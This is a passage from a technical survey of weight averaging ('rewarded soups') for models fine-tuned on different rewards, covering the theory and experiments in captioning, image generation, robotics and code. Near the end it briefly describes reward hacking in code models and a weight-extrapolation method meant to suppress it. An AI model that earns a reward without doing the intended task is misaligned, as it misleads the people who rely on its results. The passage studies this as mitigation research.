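This is a weighted average of the endpoint models with non-negative coefficients, so it lies in the soup, with λ_i proportional to μ_i η_i. When all the rewards are concave, every point of the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of them. The soup therefore covers the whole front, and Hypothesis 2 holds exactly.

With two rewards and two weights, the contours of each reward are circles around its maximum. At a Pareto-optimal point, a contour of one reward touches a contour of the other without crossing it, because if they crossed, a small step into the overlap would raise both rewards. Circles with different centres can touch between those centres only on the straight line that joins them.

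For a user who cares about several rewards, λ = μ is the right choice only when those rewards have equal curvatures. With a single weight x, rewards R_1 = 1 − x² and R_2 = 1 − 3(x − 1)², and a user who values both equally, λ = 0.5 gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25, a mean of 0.5. Lemma 2 puts three quarters of the mixture on the second model, which gives about 0.44 and 0.81, a mean of 0.625. The best compromise is nearer to the second reward's maximum because that reward falls faster as the weights move away from it. The units of a reward also matter, since multiplying R_2 by 10 multiplies η_2 by 10, and a given μ then expresses a different preference. In one captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that λ = μ was close to optimal, as the lemma predicts for rewards of similar curvature.

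### When curvature differs between directions

A reward usually depends on some weights much more than on others. Lemma 3 allows for this with two rewards, each of which has a separate curvature for every weight:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − Σ_j η_i^j (θ^j − θ_i^j)².

The superscript j is a label for the j-th weight, not a power. For a user reward of (1 − μ)R_1 + μR_2, each weight now has its own ideal interpolation coefficient,

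λ^j = μ η_2^j / [(1 − μ) η_1^j + μ η_2^j].

If R_2 is much more sensitive than R_1 to a particular weight, that weight should be close to its value in θ_2. A soup can't adjust weights individually, because it uses one λ for all of them. The best single λ is a weighted mean of the ideal coefficients for each weight, and the resulting loss in reward is proportional to their variance around that mean.

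Rame and colleagues bound the variance with the Bhatia–Davis inequality: a quantity that always lies between A and B and has mean m can't have a variance above (B − m)(m − A). To apply it they need limits on the λ^j, which come from M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, with the larger curvature on top. Let Δ_1 = R_1(θ_1) − R_1(θ_2) be the lead of the first model over the second on the first reward, and define Δ_2 likewise for the second model on the second reward. The loss, meaning the best attainable user reward minus the best in the soup, is then at most

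μ²(1 − μ)² (MΔ_1 − Δ_2)(MΔ_2 − Δ_1) / {[μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] · [(1 − μ)Δ_1 + μΔ_2]}.

When both leads equal the same number Δ, this simplifies to

μ²(1 − μ)² (M − 1)² Δ / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M].

If M = 1, the rewards have identical curvatures and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if R_2 curves exactly three times as sharply as R_1 in every direction, because then M = 3 and Δ_2 = 3Δ_1, which makes one factor of the longer formula zero. The ratio of curvatures, however large, therefore causes a loss only if it varies from one weight to another.

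### A two-parameter example

The smallest case has two weights, x and y, with endpoint models θ_1 = (0, 0) and θ_2 = (1, 1). Let

R_1 = 1 − (a x² + b y²) and R_2 = 1 − [b(x − 1)² + a(y − 1)²],

where a and b are positive and a + b = 1. If a is greater than b, the first reward depends mostly on x and the second mostly on y. Each model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so Δ_1 = Δ_2 = 1. The user values both rewards equally, so μ = 0.5.

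Every model in the soup has x = y = λ. Because a and b add up to 1, its scores are 1 − λ² and 1 − (1 − λ)² for any value of a. The mean of the two scores is highest at λ = 0.5, where it is 0.75. The chord is at 0.5 there, so the soup satisfies Hypothesis 1 by a margin of 0.25.

Without the restriction to x = y, the user can optimise each weight separately. Minimising a x² + b(x − 1)² gives x = b, and by the same reasoning y = a. Each of the two minimised sums equals ab, so the mean reward at (b, a) is 1 − ab. With a = 2/3, the ratio M is 2 and the true optimum is (1/3, 2/3). Each reward there is 7/9 (about 0.778), which is 1/36 higher than the soup's.

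| M | a | Best point in the soup | Its mean reward | True optimum | Its mean reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.778 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 10/11 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.917 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 100/101 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.010, 0.990) | 0.990 | 0.240 |

Every loss in the table equals the bound of Lemma 3 because the ideal coefficients for x and y are b and a, the two extremes that M allows, and the Bhatia–Davis inequality holds with equality for a quantity that takes only its extreme values. As M grows, the optimum approaches (0, 1), taking x from the first model and y from the second, and satisfies both rewards almost perfectly. No straight-line average comes near that point. Methods that give each weight its own coefficient, such as Fisher-weighted averaging,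 can reach it.

For M = 2, the soup captures 90% of the possible improvement over the chord, and for M = 10, it captures about 60%. In a real network, M is the most extreme ratio among billions of weights, so it could be enormous even if nearly all the ratios were close to 1. The bound would then be too pessimistic, because the loss depends on the weighted variance of the ideal coefficients, and a few unusual weights add little to that variance. When the two leads are equal, the loss can't exceed μ(1 − μ)Δ even with an infinite M. For a user who values both rewards equally, this limit is a quarter of the lead.

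The proof also yields a formula for the best single coefficient,

λ = μΔ_2 / [(1 − μ)Δ_1 + μΔ_2].

A developer can calculate it from each endpoint model's score on each reward, four scores in all, without evaluating any mixture. For the rewards with curvatures 1 and 3 above, the leads are 1 and 3, and the formula gives λ = 0.75, as before. If the leads are equal, it gives λ = μ. For real models, the result is only a starting point for a search, because the formula relies on the quadratic form.

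Lemma 3 also requires the two rewards to have the same principal directions of curvature, and it gives no bound if these differ. The directions needn't be the individual weights. Rame and colleagues defend the simpler version, in which they are, with evidence that the second-derivative matrices of networks are dominated by their diagonals, especially late in training.

### Averaging weights approximates averaging predictions

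Rame and colleagues offer a second account, their Lemma 4, which doesn't assume quadratic rewards. It compares the network with averaged weights to an ensemble of the endpoint models. The proof expands each model's prediction around the averaged weights θ_λ. To first order,

f(x, θ_1) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ ∇f · (θ_1 − θ_2),
f(x, θ_2) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ) ∇f · (θ_1 − θ_2),

where ∇f is the slope of the prediction with respect to the weights. The ensemble multiplies the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then adds them. The two slope terms cancel, which leaves

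(1 − λ) f(x, θ_1) + λ f(x, θ_2) = f(x, θ_λ) + an error of order ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖².

In the two-weight network, the error from averaging shrinks faster than the distance between the two settings of the weights. Averaging (1, 4) and (4, 1) gives an error of 2.25. The settings (1.56, 2.56) and (2.56, 1.56) also each output about 4, but they are a third as far apart. Their average outputs about 4.25, so the error is about 0.25, a ninth as large.

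Lemma 4 doesn't establish Hypothesis 1 on its own, because it doesn't show that the ensemble reaches the chord. For a language model, we can define the prediction as the list of probabilities of all complete answers. The expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so an ensemble that averages them scores exactly on the chord, like the random routing described earlier. By Lemma 4, the averaged weights then score within an error of order ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖² of the chord. This explains why closely related models don't collapse when averaged. Any surplus above the chord has to come from the second-order terms that the lemma discards, which also determine the sign of the gap in the concavity argument.

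In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also averaged the models' predictions. This ensemble scored better than the averaged weights, so the two methods are similar there but not interchangeable.

### Linear features inside the network

If averaging weights resembles averaging predictions, the resemblance might begin in the earlier layers. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked for it in the features of image classifiers, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They say two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, at every layer, the features of the averaged network are a positive multiple of the average of the two networks' features.

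The experiments covered several architectures on three image datasets, at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Whenever two networks were linearly mode connected, the directions matched closely in nearly all layers. The match wasn't trivial, since the features of the two original networks pointed in clearly different directions. Independently trained pairs that were not mode connected didn't show this match.

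At the output layer, the property limits the averaged network's error rate. Suppose each endpoint network misclassifies at most a share ε of the images. If both give the correct class the highest score, so does the average of their scores, and rescaling that average doesn't change which class scores highest. The averaged network can therefore misclassify an image only if at least one endpoint does, which happens for at most a share 2ε of the images.

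Zhou and colleagues trace the property to two conditions. One concerns the function max(0, z), called ReLU, which many networks apply between layers. It has to behave as if it were linear, which it does whenever its inputs in the two networks have the same sign. The other condition concerns the multiplication in each layer. Let W_1 and W_2 be the weight matrices of one layer in the two networks, and H_1 and H_2 the features that enter it. At the midpoint,

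½(W_1 + W_2) · ½(H_1 + H_2) = ½(W_1H_1 + W_2H_2) − ¼(W_1 − W_2)(H_1 − H_2).

The first term on the right is the average that linearity requires, so the last term must be zero. In the two-weight network, the last term is −¼ · (4 − 1) · (1 − 4) = 2.25, which is exactly the excess in the output.

When the two networks are close, the last term is very small because it is a product of two small differences. It can also vanish because the differences cancel in the multiplication. In the connected networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the weights and features often differed substantially while the product was negligible, so closeness is probably not the only way to satisfy the condition.

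These networks all shared a single task. Zhou, Chen and colleagues studied a case closer to that of different rewards in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024). They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network on different tasks, then averaged the weights. The features of the averaged network approximately equalled the average of the fine-tuned networks' features in both length and direction, for image models and for the text model T5. They also averaged the features of two fine-tuned image models at an intermediate layer and passed the result through the remaining layers of the original pre-trained model. The combined model could do both tasks, whereas features from only one fine-tuned model supported only that model's task. They linked this property to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the weights, and found that longer pre-training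 strengthened it.

Even if the logits, or raw output scores, change linearly between the two models, the expected reward may not. A classifier's usual loss is convex in the logits, so by Jensen's inequality the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of the two models' losses. A language model's expected reward isn't concave in its logits, because converting logits to probabilities can put the averaged model's reward above or below the average of the two models' rewards, as it did for the win probabilities in the previous section. Suppose a model chooses between a good answer, worth 1, and a bad one, worth 0. If the logit difference in favour of the good answer is 0 in one model and 4 in the other, averaging the logits gives a higher expected reward than the average of the two models' rewards. With differences of −6 and −2, it gives a lower one. In this example, averaging works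 when neither model prefers the bad answer, and a well pre-trained model is more likely to start that way.

### A bound for strongly concave rewards

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) extends the theory beyond quadratic rewards. Its method, SAGE, generates traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. It trains one expert model for adversarial (dangerous) driving and one for realistic driving, each on a mix of both rewards. The adversarial expert maximises βR_adv + (1 − β)R_real with β = 0.9, and the realism expert swaps the two coefficients.

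For quadratic rewards with equal curvature, the effect of β is easy to calculate. The two experts lie on the line between the maxima of the pure rewards, a tenth of the way in from each end. For a user who gives adversariality a preference weight μ between 1 − β and β, here from 0.1 to 0.9, the soup contains the exact optimum. The right share of the adversarial expert is

λ = (μ + β − 1) / (2β − 1),

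so μ = 0.3 requires λ = 0.25. Outside this range, the loss grows with the square of the distance from μ to the nearer limit. The discussion in the paper has the effect of β backwards. It states that values near 0.5 widen the range of exact solutions, but β = 0.6 gives only the range from 0.4 to 0.6, while β = 1 covers every preference. What mixed training does offer is closer endpoints. With β = 0.9 they are 80% as far apart as the pure maxima, which reduces errors of order ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖² by 36%.

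SAGE's main theorem assumes that both rewards are L-smooth and m-strongly concave, meaning that they bend downwards by at least m in every direction, and that each expert is the exact maximum of its own mixed reward. The loss to the user is then at most

max(|c_1|L_1, |c_2|L_2)² / (2m_μ) · ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²,

with c_1 = (μ + β − 1)/(2β − 1) and c_2 = (β − μ)/(2β − 1). Here L_1 and L_2 are the smoothness constants of the experts' rewards, and m_μ is the strong-concavity constant of the user's reward. The appendix reverses the meaning of μ; these formulas keep the main text's definition, the weight on adversariality.

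The proof uses the fact that a strongly concave function is close to its maximum wherever its slope is small. The slope of the user's reward is c_1 times the slope of the first expert's reward plus c_2 times the slope of the second's. Each expert's reward has zero slope at that expert's weights, and by smoothness its slope elsewhere is at most L_1 or L_2 times the distance from them. Every point on the line segment between the experts is within ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ of both, so when the experts are close, the slope of the user's reward is small along the whole segment.

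The bound is loose because the theorem is so general. In the two-parameter example with a = 2/3 and pure rewards (β = 1), L is 4/3, m is 2/3 and the squared distance is 2, so the theorem limits the loss to 2/3. The actual loss is 1/36, and it could not exceed 0.25, since the soup reaches 0.75 and no model can score more than 1. The theorem is less useful for estimating the loss than for showing that, if the curvature stays fixed, the loss shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance.

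The researchers fine-tuned DenseTNT, a network that predicts vehicle movements, on 370 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and ran the results in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They report that rewards along the line between the experts "closely track or even exceed" the chord. Averaging weights also gave a better trade-off between danger and realism than averaging either the logits or the trajectories. This is the reverse of the captioning result, perhaps because averaging a path that swerves with one that goes straight can produce a poor path.

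The published scores are less uniform than this description. They cover three settings of the adversarial weight, 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Measure | Weight 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mean of the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward, car replays its recorded path | 1.065 | 2.523 | 4.121 | 2.593 |
| Adversarial reward, car reacts using a learned policy | 0.722 | 0.819 | 1.400 | 1.061 |
| Penalty for unnatural behaviour, replayed path (lower is better) | 0.332 | 0.483 | 1.429 | 0.881 |

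At the middle setting, realism is much better than the mean of the extremes, but the adversarial reward is slightly below its corresponding mean for the replayed path and well below it for the reacting car. It is unclear whether these rows test the condition, because the table's caption describes separately trained weights, while the main text presents them as evidence of steering at test time. SAGE also generates several candidate trajectories and keeps the one that best suits the user, which affects the scores independently of the averaging. The experts also trained on the same 370 scenes. The experiment therefore supports smooth control over the trade-off better than it supports a reward above the chord.

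### How realistic the assumptions are

The quadratic lemmas and SAGE's theorem rest on the assumption that each endpoint model maximizes its training reward. Fine-tuning usually stops well before that point, and a KL penalty is designed to pull the model away from the maximum of the raw reward. Rame and colleagues' results contradict the assumption in at least one case. When they mixed 10% or 20% of an image generator trained on one aesthetic reward into a generator trained on another, the second generator's score on its own reward rose, so it can't have been at the maximum before mixing.

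Stopping early is a bigger problem for Hypothesis 2 than for Hypothesis 1. Suppose two rewards have equal curvature, R_i = 1 − ‖θ − m_i‖², with maxima at m_1 = (0, 0) and m_2 = (1, 0), and that both runs start from (0.5, 1) and stop halfway to their maxima. The resulting models are at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5). Their midpoint scores 0.5 on each reward, above the two models' average of about 0.44, as Jensen's inequality guarantees. But the point (0.5, 0) scores 0.75 on both rewards, and no interpolation between the two models can reach it.

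Concavity is an even stronger assumption. A function that is concave over the whole weight space and bounded below must be constant, so a non-constant reward between 0 and 1 can be concave only locally. SAGE's main text refers to a local region, although its appendix states the assumption for any two sets of weights. Being near one maximum is also not enough, because each reward must stay at or above the chord all the way to the model trained on the other reward. The bell-shaped reward R = exp(−t²), where t is the distance from its maximum, shows why. With endpoints at t = 0 and t = 1, the midpoint scores 0.78 and the chord is at 0.68, so the reward passes. If the second endpoint moves out to t = 2, the midpoint scores 0.37 and the chord is at 0.51, so the reward fails.

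Other theoretical work still needs such assumptions. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) describe earlier methods of this kind as largely heuristic and prove a bound for combining language models with different preferences. Their theorem covers mixtures of logits rather than weights, and it assumes that every reward is a linear function of features that the reference model already computes. The bound stays above zero even if the specialised models can reproduce the ideal logits exactly.

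None of these results proves that fine-tuned weights stay close. Rame and colleagues say that pre-training keeps the weights from diverging during fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that linear mode connectivity "currently lacks full theoretical guarantees". There is also no universal threshold for "close". In the two-weight network, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the distance between two models. Distance in weight space therefore predicts little unless we also measure how sharply the rewards curve along the line between the models.

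## Experiments with models trained on different rewards

Only experiments can settle whether models fine-tuned on different rewards stay close enough to average well. Rame and colleagues ran the first ones in 2023, on text, images and a simulated robot. For each task, they took an existing model with its usual settings and training algorithm, changed only the reward between runs, and scored the fine-tuned models and their averages on test data.

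| Task | Model | Rewards | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts | LLaMA-7b | Completeness, faithfulness | PPO on low-rank adapters |
| Stack Exchange answers, film reviews, assistant replies | LLaMA-7b | Two general quality models per task, or four for the assistant | PPO on low-rank adapters |
| Captions for photographs in the COCO collection | ExpansionNetv2 | BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr | A variant of REINFORCE |
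| Images from text | Diffusion model with 2.2 billion weights | Two aesthetic models (ava and cafe) and a safety score | One round of reward-weighted training on the model's own images |
| Finding a described object in an image | UnIVAL | Accuracy on small, medium and large objects | Cross-entropy plus REINFORCE |
| Answering questions about images | OFA | BLEU1, METEOR | REINFORCE |
| Running humanoid | Small six-layer network | Speed, or speed minus a penalty for effort | PPO |

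PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms that make high-reward outputs more probable, and PPO also limits how far each update moves the model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small matrices added to a network, and training changes only these matrices.

### What the plots and areas measure

To check Hypothesis 1, Rame and colleagues mostly drew plots with one reward on each axis. Each model is a point, and the averaged models form a curve as λ goes from 0 to 1. They counted the hypothesis as confirmed if the curve lay above the straight line between the two endpoint models.

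This test is weaker than the condition itself, because the line doesn't show which λ belongs to which point. The invented pair that failed the condition at λ = 0.25 would pass this test, because its average lies above the line even though its faithfulness is below the chord.

To test Hypothesis 2, Rame and colleagues compared against scalarised models, which they trained for a range of preference weights on some tasks and, to save computation, only for μ = 0.5 on others. They compared fronts using the hypervolume, which reduces a front to one number. Researchers usually measure the area between the front and a bad reference point, so larger is better. Rame and colleagues instead measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For example, if the endpoint models score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the ideal point is (1, 1), a straight front between them leaves an area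 of 0.5, while a front that bends out through (0.8, 0.8) leaves 0.2. The area depends on the units of the rewards and on the chosen point, so it is useful for comparing methods on the same task but not for comparing results across tasks.

### Summaries and other text

On news summaries, the soup had a higher hypervolume than scalarised training, 0.367 against 0.340. On Reddit posts, scalarised training was slightly higher, at 1.186 against 1.176. Neither comparison has an error bar. In a poster by Rame and colleagues, the news plot runs from about 1.0 to 1.8 for completeness and from about −1.8 to −1.0 for faithfulness, so the difference of 0.027 is roughly 4% of the plotted area. Both soups also lay above the line between their endpoint models. These results suggest that two training runs did about as well as a whole series of scalarised runs.

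On the other text tasks, the curves again lay above the line and passed through or near the scalarised model for μ = 0.5. These tasks are less demanding tests because their reward models all judge whether an answer is adequate and differ mainly in architecture and training, so the rewards largely agree and there is little to trade off. For the assistant, Rame and colleagues also averaged four models in equal parts and got a usable compromise, but this is only one of the many mixtures that Hypothesis 1 covers.

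A reward model might give high scores to broken text, so the experiments also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a piece of writing. The perplexity of the news summaries moved gradually from one endpoint's value to the other's, with no sign of a breakdown in between.

### Captions, where the scores appear against λ

The captioning experiment provides the most direct evidence on Hypothesis 1, because Rame and colleagues plotted each score against λ. The rewards were formulas that compare a generated caption with captions written by people. BLEU1 measures how many of the generated caption's words also appear in the human captions, and BLEU4 does the same for runs of four words. ROUGE measures how much of the human captions' wording the generated caption recovers, METEOR counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. All runs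 started from a network that its developers had already optimised for CIDEr.

As the weights were interpolated between a model trained on BLEU1 and one trained on ROUGE, both scores moved steadily in the expected direction. ROUGE followed a quadratic curve and BLEU1 a straight line. The condition's lower bound is the straight line between the two models' scores, so BLEU1 met it with no margin, and noise alone could push a measured score below it. Rame and colleagues repeated the training with a second random seed for each reward and found that the results varied somewhat but the hypothesis held for every pairing. It also held when they trained all the layers instead of only the part that writes the text.

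Scalarised training and the soup each reached a hypervolume of 0.140. Varying μ across the scalarised models and varying λ across the soup also gave similar curves for all the metrics.

Some of those metrics, such as BLEU2, were neither training rewards nor weighted sums of them. The averages often did better than both endpoint models on these metrics, and the best λ gave more weight to the model whose reward was more similar to the metric. Lemma 1 doesn't cover such cases in general, so this is evidence that a soup can serve some users whose preferences fall outside the theory.

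They then averaged five networks in equal parts, one for each reward. The initial network served as the CIDEr model, because further training on CIDEr had not improved any metric. The average beat the initial network on every metric except CIDEr. This shows that the average was useful, but it tests neither hypothesis, because the average was not compared with the chord or with a scalarised model.

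Setting λ equal to μ worked well for captions but has since worked less well for language models. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) trained one expert per reward with the rewarded-soup recipe on three tasks, then compared λ = μ with an oracle choice of coefficients. On summarisation, λ = μ lost 24.7% of the attainable utility (the user's weighted score), the largest loss of the three tasks. Other coefficients can therefore give a user a much better model than copying their preferences into λ does. This fits Lemma 2, in which the right λ depends on curvature as well as preference, but it has no bearing on whether the averages lie above the chord.

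The clearest disappointment in captioning was METEOR. Training on it lowered the other scores, and when Rame and colleagues paired it with BLEU1, scalarised training gave a better front than the soup. With BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are more alike, the soup was clearly ahead. They conclude that soups compare better with scalarised training when the rewards are similar, and offer two explanations. Opposed rewards may push the endpoint weights further apart, or their curvatures may differ more, which would loosen the bound in Lemma 3. Both explanations are conjectures, and the pattern comes from a handful of reward pairs.

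### An image generator that beats its own specialist

For image generation, Rame and colleagues produced 10,000 images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. They scored the images with two aesthetic reward models, ava, which was trained on 250,000 rated photographs, and cafe, which was trained on 3,500 real-life and anime images. For each reward model, they discarded the lower-scoring half of the images and fine-tuned the diffusion model on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher scores. The fine-tuning was a single round on fixed data and changed only 10% of the diffusion model's weights.

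Training on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model trained on cafe did badly on ava. Averages with λ = 0.1 or 0.2, where λ is the cafe model's share, still scored higher than the ava model on both rewards, though one would expect mixing in some of the cafe model to lower the ava score. These averages were well above the chord for ava, because the chord slopes down from the ava model's score.

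The soup also gave a better front than scalarised training. A soup cannot beat perfectly optimised scalarised runs, so the runs here must have fallen short of the best possible trade-offs. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, as in an ordinary model soup, and that this benefit comes on top of the trade-off between rewards. Training lasted only one round, so more of it could probably have improved the scalarised runs a lot. The result is therefore better evidence about soups under limited training than about how they compare with the true Pareto front.

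Once a third reward, nsfw, was added, the scalarised model scored higher than the soup. The nsfw reward scores how unlikely an image is to be unsafe, and it conflicts with image quality because the detector flags poor images less often. Rame and colleagues propose training a scalarised model first and then specialising copies of it, which would give the endpoint models a better common starting point. Averages that score below the scalarised model could still lie above the chord.

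### Objects, questions and a humanoid

In the object-finding task, training on small objects made the model worse on large ones, and interpolating between the small-object and large-object models moved performance smoothly from one to the other. An equal average of the small, medium and large specialists matched the scalarised model, but both did about as well as the network before this training. A user who cares equally about all sizes would therefore have gained nothing from either. For question answering, Rame and colleagues report a front between the BLEU1 and METEOR models, which supports the claim about the line between the endpoints.

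The humanoid experiment fine-tuned a simulated robot's running policy on two rewards. The risky reward was speed alone, and the cautious one subtracted the sum of the squared actions to penalise violent movements. Both runs started from a policy that had already learned to run. The weight-averaged models scored above the line between the endpoint models, including when the researchers tried other learning rates and settings. A model trained on the average of the two rewards (μ = 0.5), which halves the penalty, did slightly better than the weight-averaged models. As with METEOR and nsfw, the evidence supports the claim that weight-averaged models score above the line, but counts against the claim that they match models trained on a mix of the rewards.

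### A scalarised model as a third ingredient

In captioning, Rame and colleagues also averaged the two specialists with the scalarised model trained on equal parts of BLEU1 and ROUGE. This gave a better front than averaging the two specialists alone.

This counts against Hypothesis 2. The scalarised model came from the same initialisation and procedure, so it belongs to the attainable weights. If mixtures that include it dominate some mixtures of the two specialists, the two-model soup misses part of the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the result limits the "strict Pareto optimality" of their method.

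Hypothesis 1 is not refuted, because it compares averages only with their own endpoint models. Suppose again that two specialists score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that a scalarised model scores (0.8, 0.8). An average of the two specialists at λ = 0.25 that scores (0.82, 0.33) satisfies the condition, since the chord there is (0.75, 0.25). An equal average of the first specialist and the scalarised model has a chord of (0.9, 0.4). If the condition also holds for this pair, the new average beats the old one on both rewards, which gives a better front. The new pairs may also be closer together in weight space, which reduces the possible dip between them.

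Rame and colleagues calculated the expected reward for users whose preference weights were spread evenly between two rewards, and found that scalarised training needed many more than two runs to match a two-run soup. Someone with enough compute for four or five runs could train the specialists, add a few scalarised models, and interpolate between all of them.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* merges experts during training. Each expert trains on its own reward for a number of steps, then the method merges the experts and all of them continue from the merged weights. The experiments used three equally important rewards per task and trained with PPO. The figures below are average rewards, except that the last row also includes ROUGE.

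| Task | Scalarised training | Rewarded soup | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

The soup matched or slightly beat scalarised training, which agrees with the 2023 results. The molecule and DNA figures average only the outputs that no other output of the same model dominated, so they reflect each model's best outputs rather than its typical ones. For the summaries, the researchers tried seven sets of merging coefficients and kept the best. Repeated merging still beat the chosen soup on all three reward models, by 0.020, 0.005 and 0.010. These gains are small but consistent with the third ingredient, that better weights exist outside the soup. The chord can't be tested with this study because it gives only one merged model per method and no scores along a path.

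### A larger test on program code

The text models of 2023 were small by current standards. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tested interpolation on language models with 32 billion and 7 billion weights that solve programming contest problems. A contest program must give the right answers within time and memory limits. A brute-force program may pass every small-input test but run out of time on a large input.

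Zheng and colleagues built a family of rewards from this difference. The reward R_k is 1 if a program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise. They used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, plus R_∞, which requires passing all the tests. They trained one model on each of the six rewards, from a shared initialisation and with no KL penalty. They repeated this in three settings for the larger model: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and agentic coding in a terminal.

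The rewards are nested, so a program that earns R_∞ also earns all the others. A model that solved every problem efficiently would be best on all six, so the rewards don't force a trade-off, but one still appeared. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark, the researchers ran every program on the full set of tests and sorted the failures into resource-limit failures, where the program exceeds the time or memory limit, correctness failures, where it gives a wrong answer or crashes, and format errors, where the output contains no readable program.

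Averaged over three random seeds, the 32B model with reasoning alone had 17.3% resource-limit failures and 37.5% correctness failures when trained on inputs of up to 1,000 characters, compared with 8.7% and 49.0% when trained on all the tests. These differences are several times the variation between seeds. The pass rates on LiveCodeBench were almost the same, at 61.7% and 61.6%, so the stricter reward mostly replaced resource-limit failures with correctness failures.

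One published example shows how this can happen. The problem asks where a set of horizontal bars comes to rest after falling down a grid. A model trained with the tool on the loosest reward solved it in all five attempts. It tried several clever methods, then abandoned them and simulated the fall directly. The model trained on the strictest reward failed all five attempts; it used a segment tree, a data structure that makes such calculations fast, and got the answer wrong.

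A program that runs out of time might also contain a bug, which would blur the two categories. Zheng and colleagues checked this by giving the timed-out programs 100 times as long to run, and 16% to 40% of them passed. After another language model judged the unresolved cases, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures moved to the other category, depending on the setting. The trade-off kept the same shape after these changes. It appeared wherever problems were near the limit of a model's ability. For the 32B model these were the hard problems, and for the 7B model they were already the medium ones.

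They then interpolated between a model θ_low, trained on a loose reward, and a model θ_high, trained on a strict one:

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_low + α θ_high.

As α increased from 0 to 1, resource-limit failures fell and correctness failures rose, following the same curve as the separately trained models. The solve rate barely changed. Interpolating between the models from two training runs therefore reproduced a frontier that otherwise took six runs.

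This is mainly evidence that averaged models perform about as well as separately trained ones. Zheng and colleagues trained the intermediate models on intermediate thresholds, not on weighted sums of the rewards. In another experiment, however, they trained a model on the equally weighted sum of the six rewards, giving it one sixth of a point for each threshold its program met. That model landed on the same curve.

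The evidence on the chord is only partial. R_∞ is the solve rate on the full tests, and it is almost equal at both ends, so a flat line means that R_∞ stays close to its chord. But every evaluation used the full tests, so there is no curve for the looser reward. The two failure rates can't replace that curve, because nobody trained a model to maximise either of them.

A different training procedure can improve on the shared curve. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 32B model to repair its own failed programs, using statistics on how they had failed. With reasoning alone, both kinds of failure became less frequent, and the LiveCodeBench pass rate rose to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a control that had the same number of extra attempts without the information. Gains in the other settings were smaller and less consistent. Any frontier that interpolation recovers is therefore specific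 to one training procedure, which is how Rame and colleagues define it for Hypothesis 2.

### Going past the endpoints

Hypothesis 1 covers only non-negative coefficients, but the formula for θ_α also works for α below 0 or above 1. At α = 1.5, for instance, it gives 1.5 θ_high − 0.5 θ_low, which exaggerates the differences between the strict model and the loose one. Zheng and colleagues call this extrapolation. With the 32B model and the Python tool, the solve rate stayed nearly flat for α from −0.5 to 1.5, and the trade-off between the two kinds of failure continued beyond the trained models at α = 0 and α = 1.

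At more extreme values of α, the models collapsed and format errors rose sharply, mostly because the model reached its limit on tokens (the word fragments it writes) before producing a program. The trend continued most cleanly for agentic coding, while the results for reasoning alone were more scattered and declined earlier. The stable range was narrower for the 7B model, where format errors dominated once α fell below −1.

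The researchers see extrapolation as a way to suppress reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what its designers intended. They train a model on a deliberately loose reward to bring out the unwanted habit, then move the strict model's weights away from that model's. At α = 2, the extrapolated model's correct programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's, over 141 medium and hard problems that both had solved. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's ran 1.30 times as fast. These figures exclude problems that the extrapolated model could no longer solve.

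### What a flat average can hide

Models with the same solve rate can solve different problems. Of the 123 hard problems, Zheng and colleagues found that 24.4% were solvable at every α they tried and 28.5% at none. The other 47.2%, or 58 problems, were solvable at only some values of α.

Part of this turnover must be chance, because each model had only ten attempts per problem. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail all ten about 35% of the time. But neighbouring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems, and the overlap fell steadily to about 55% between the two extremes. Chance alone would produce as much turnover between neighbouring values of α as between distant ones, so moving along the line does change which problems a model can solve.

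In a test of mode connectivity, the gap on an average reward can be zero even when large losses on some inputs are offset by equal gains on others. A user who sends only one type of prompt could therefore find an averaged model much worse than an endpoint, even though every average score lies on the straight line between the endpoints' scores.

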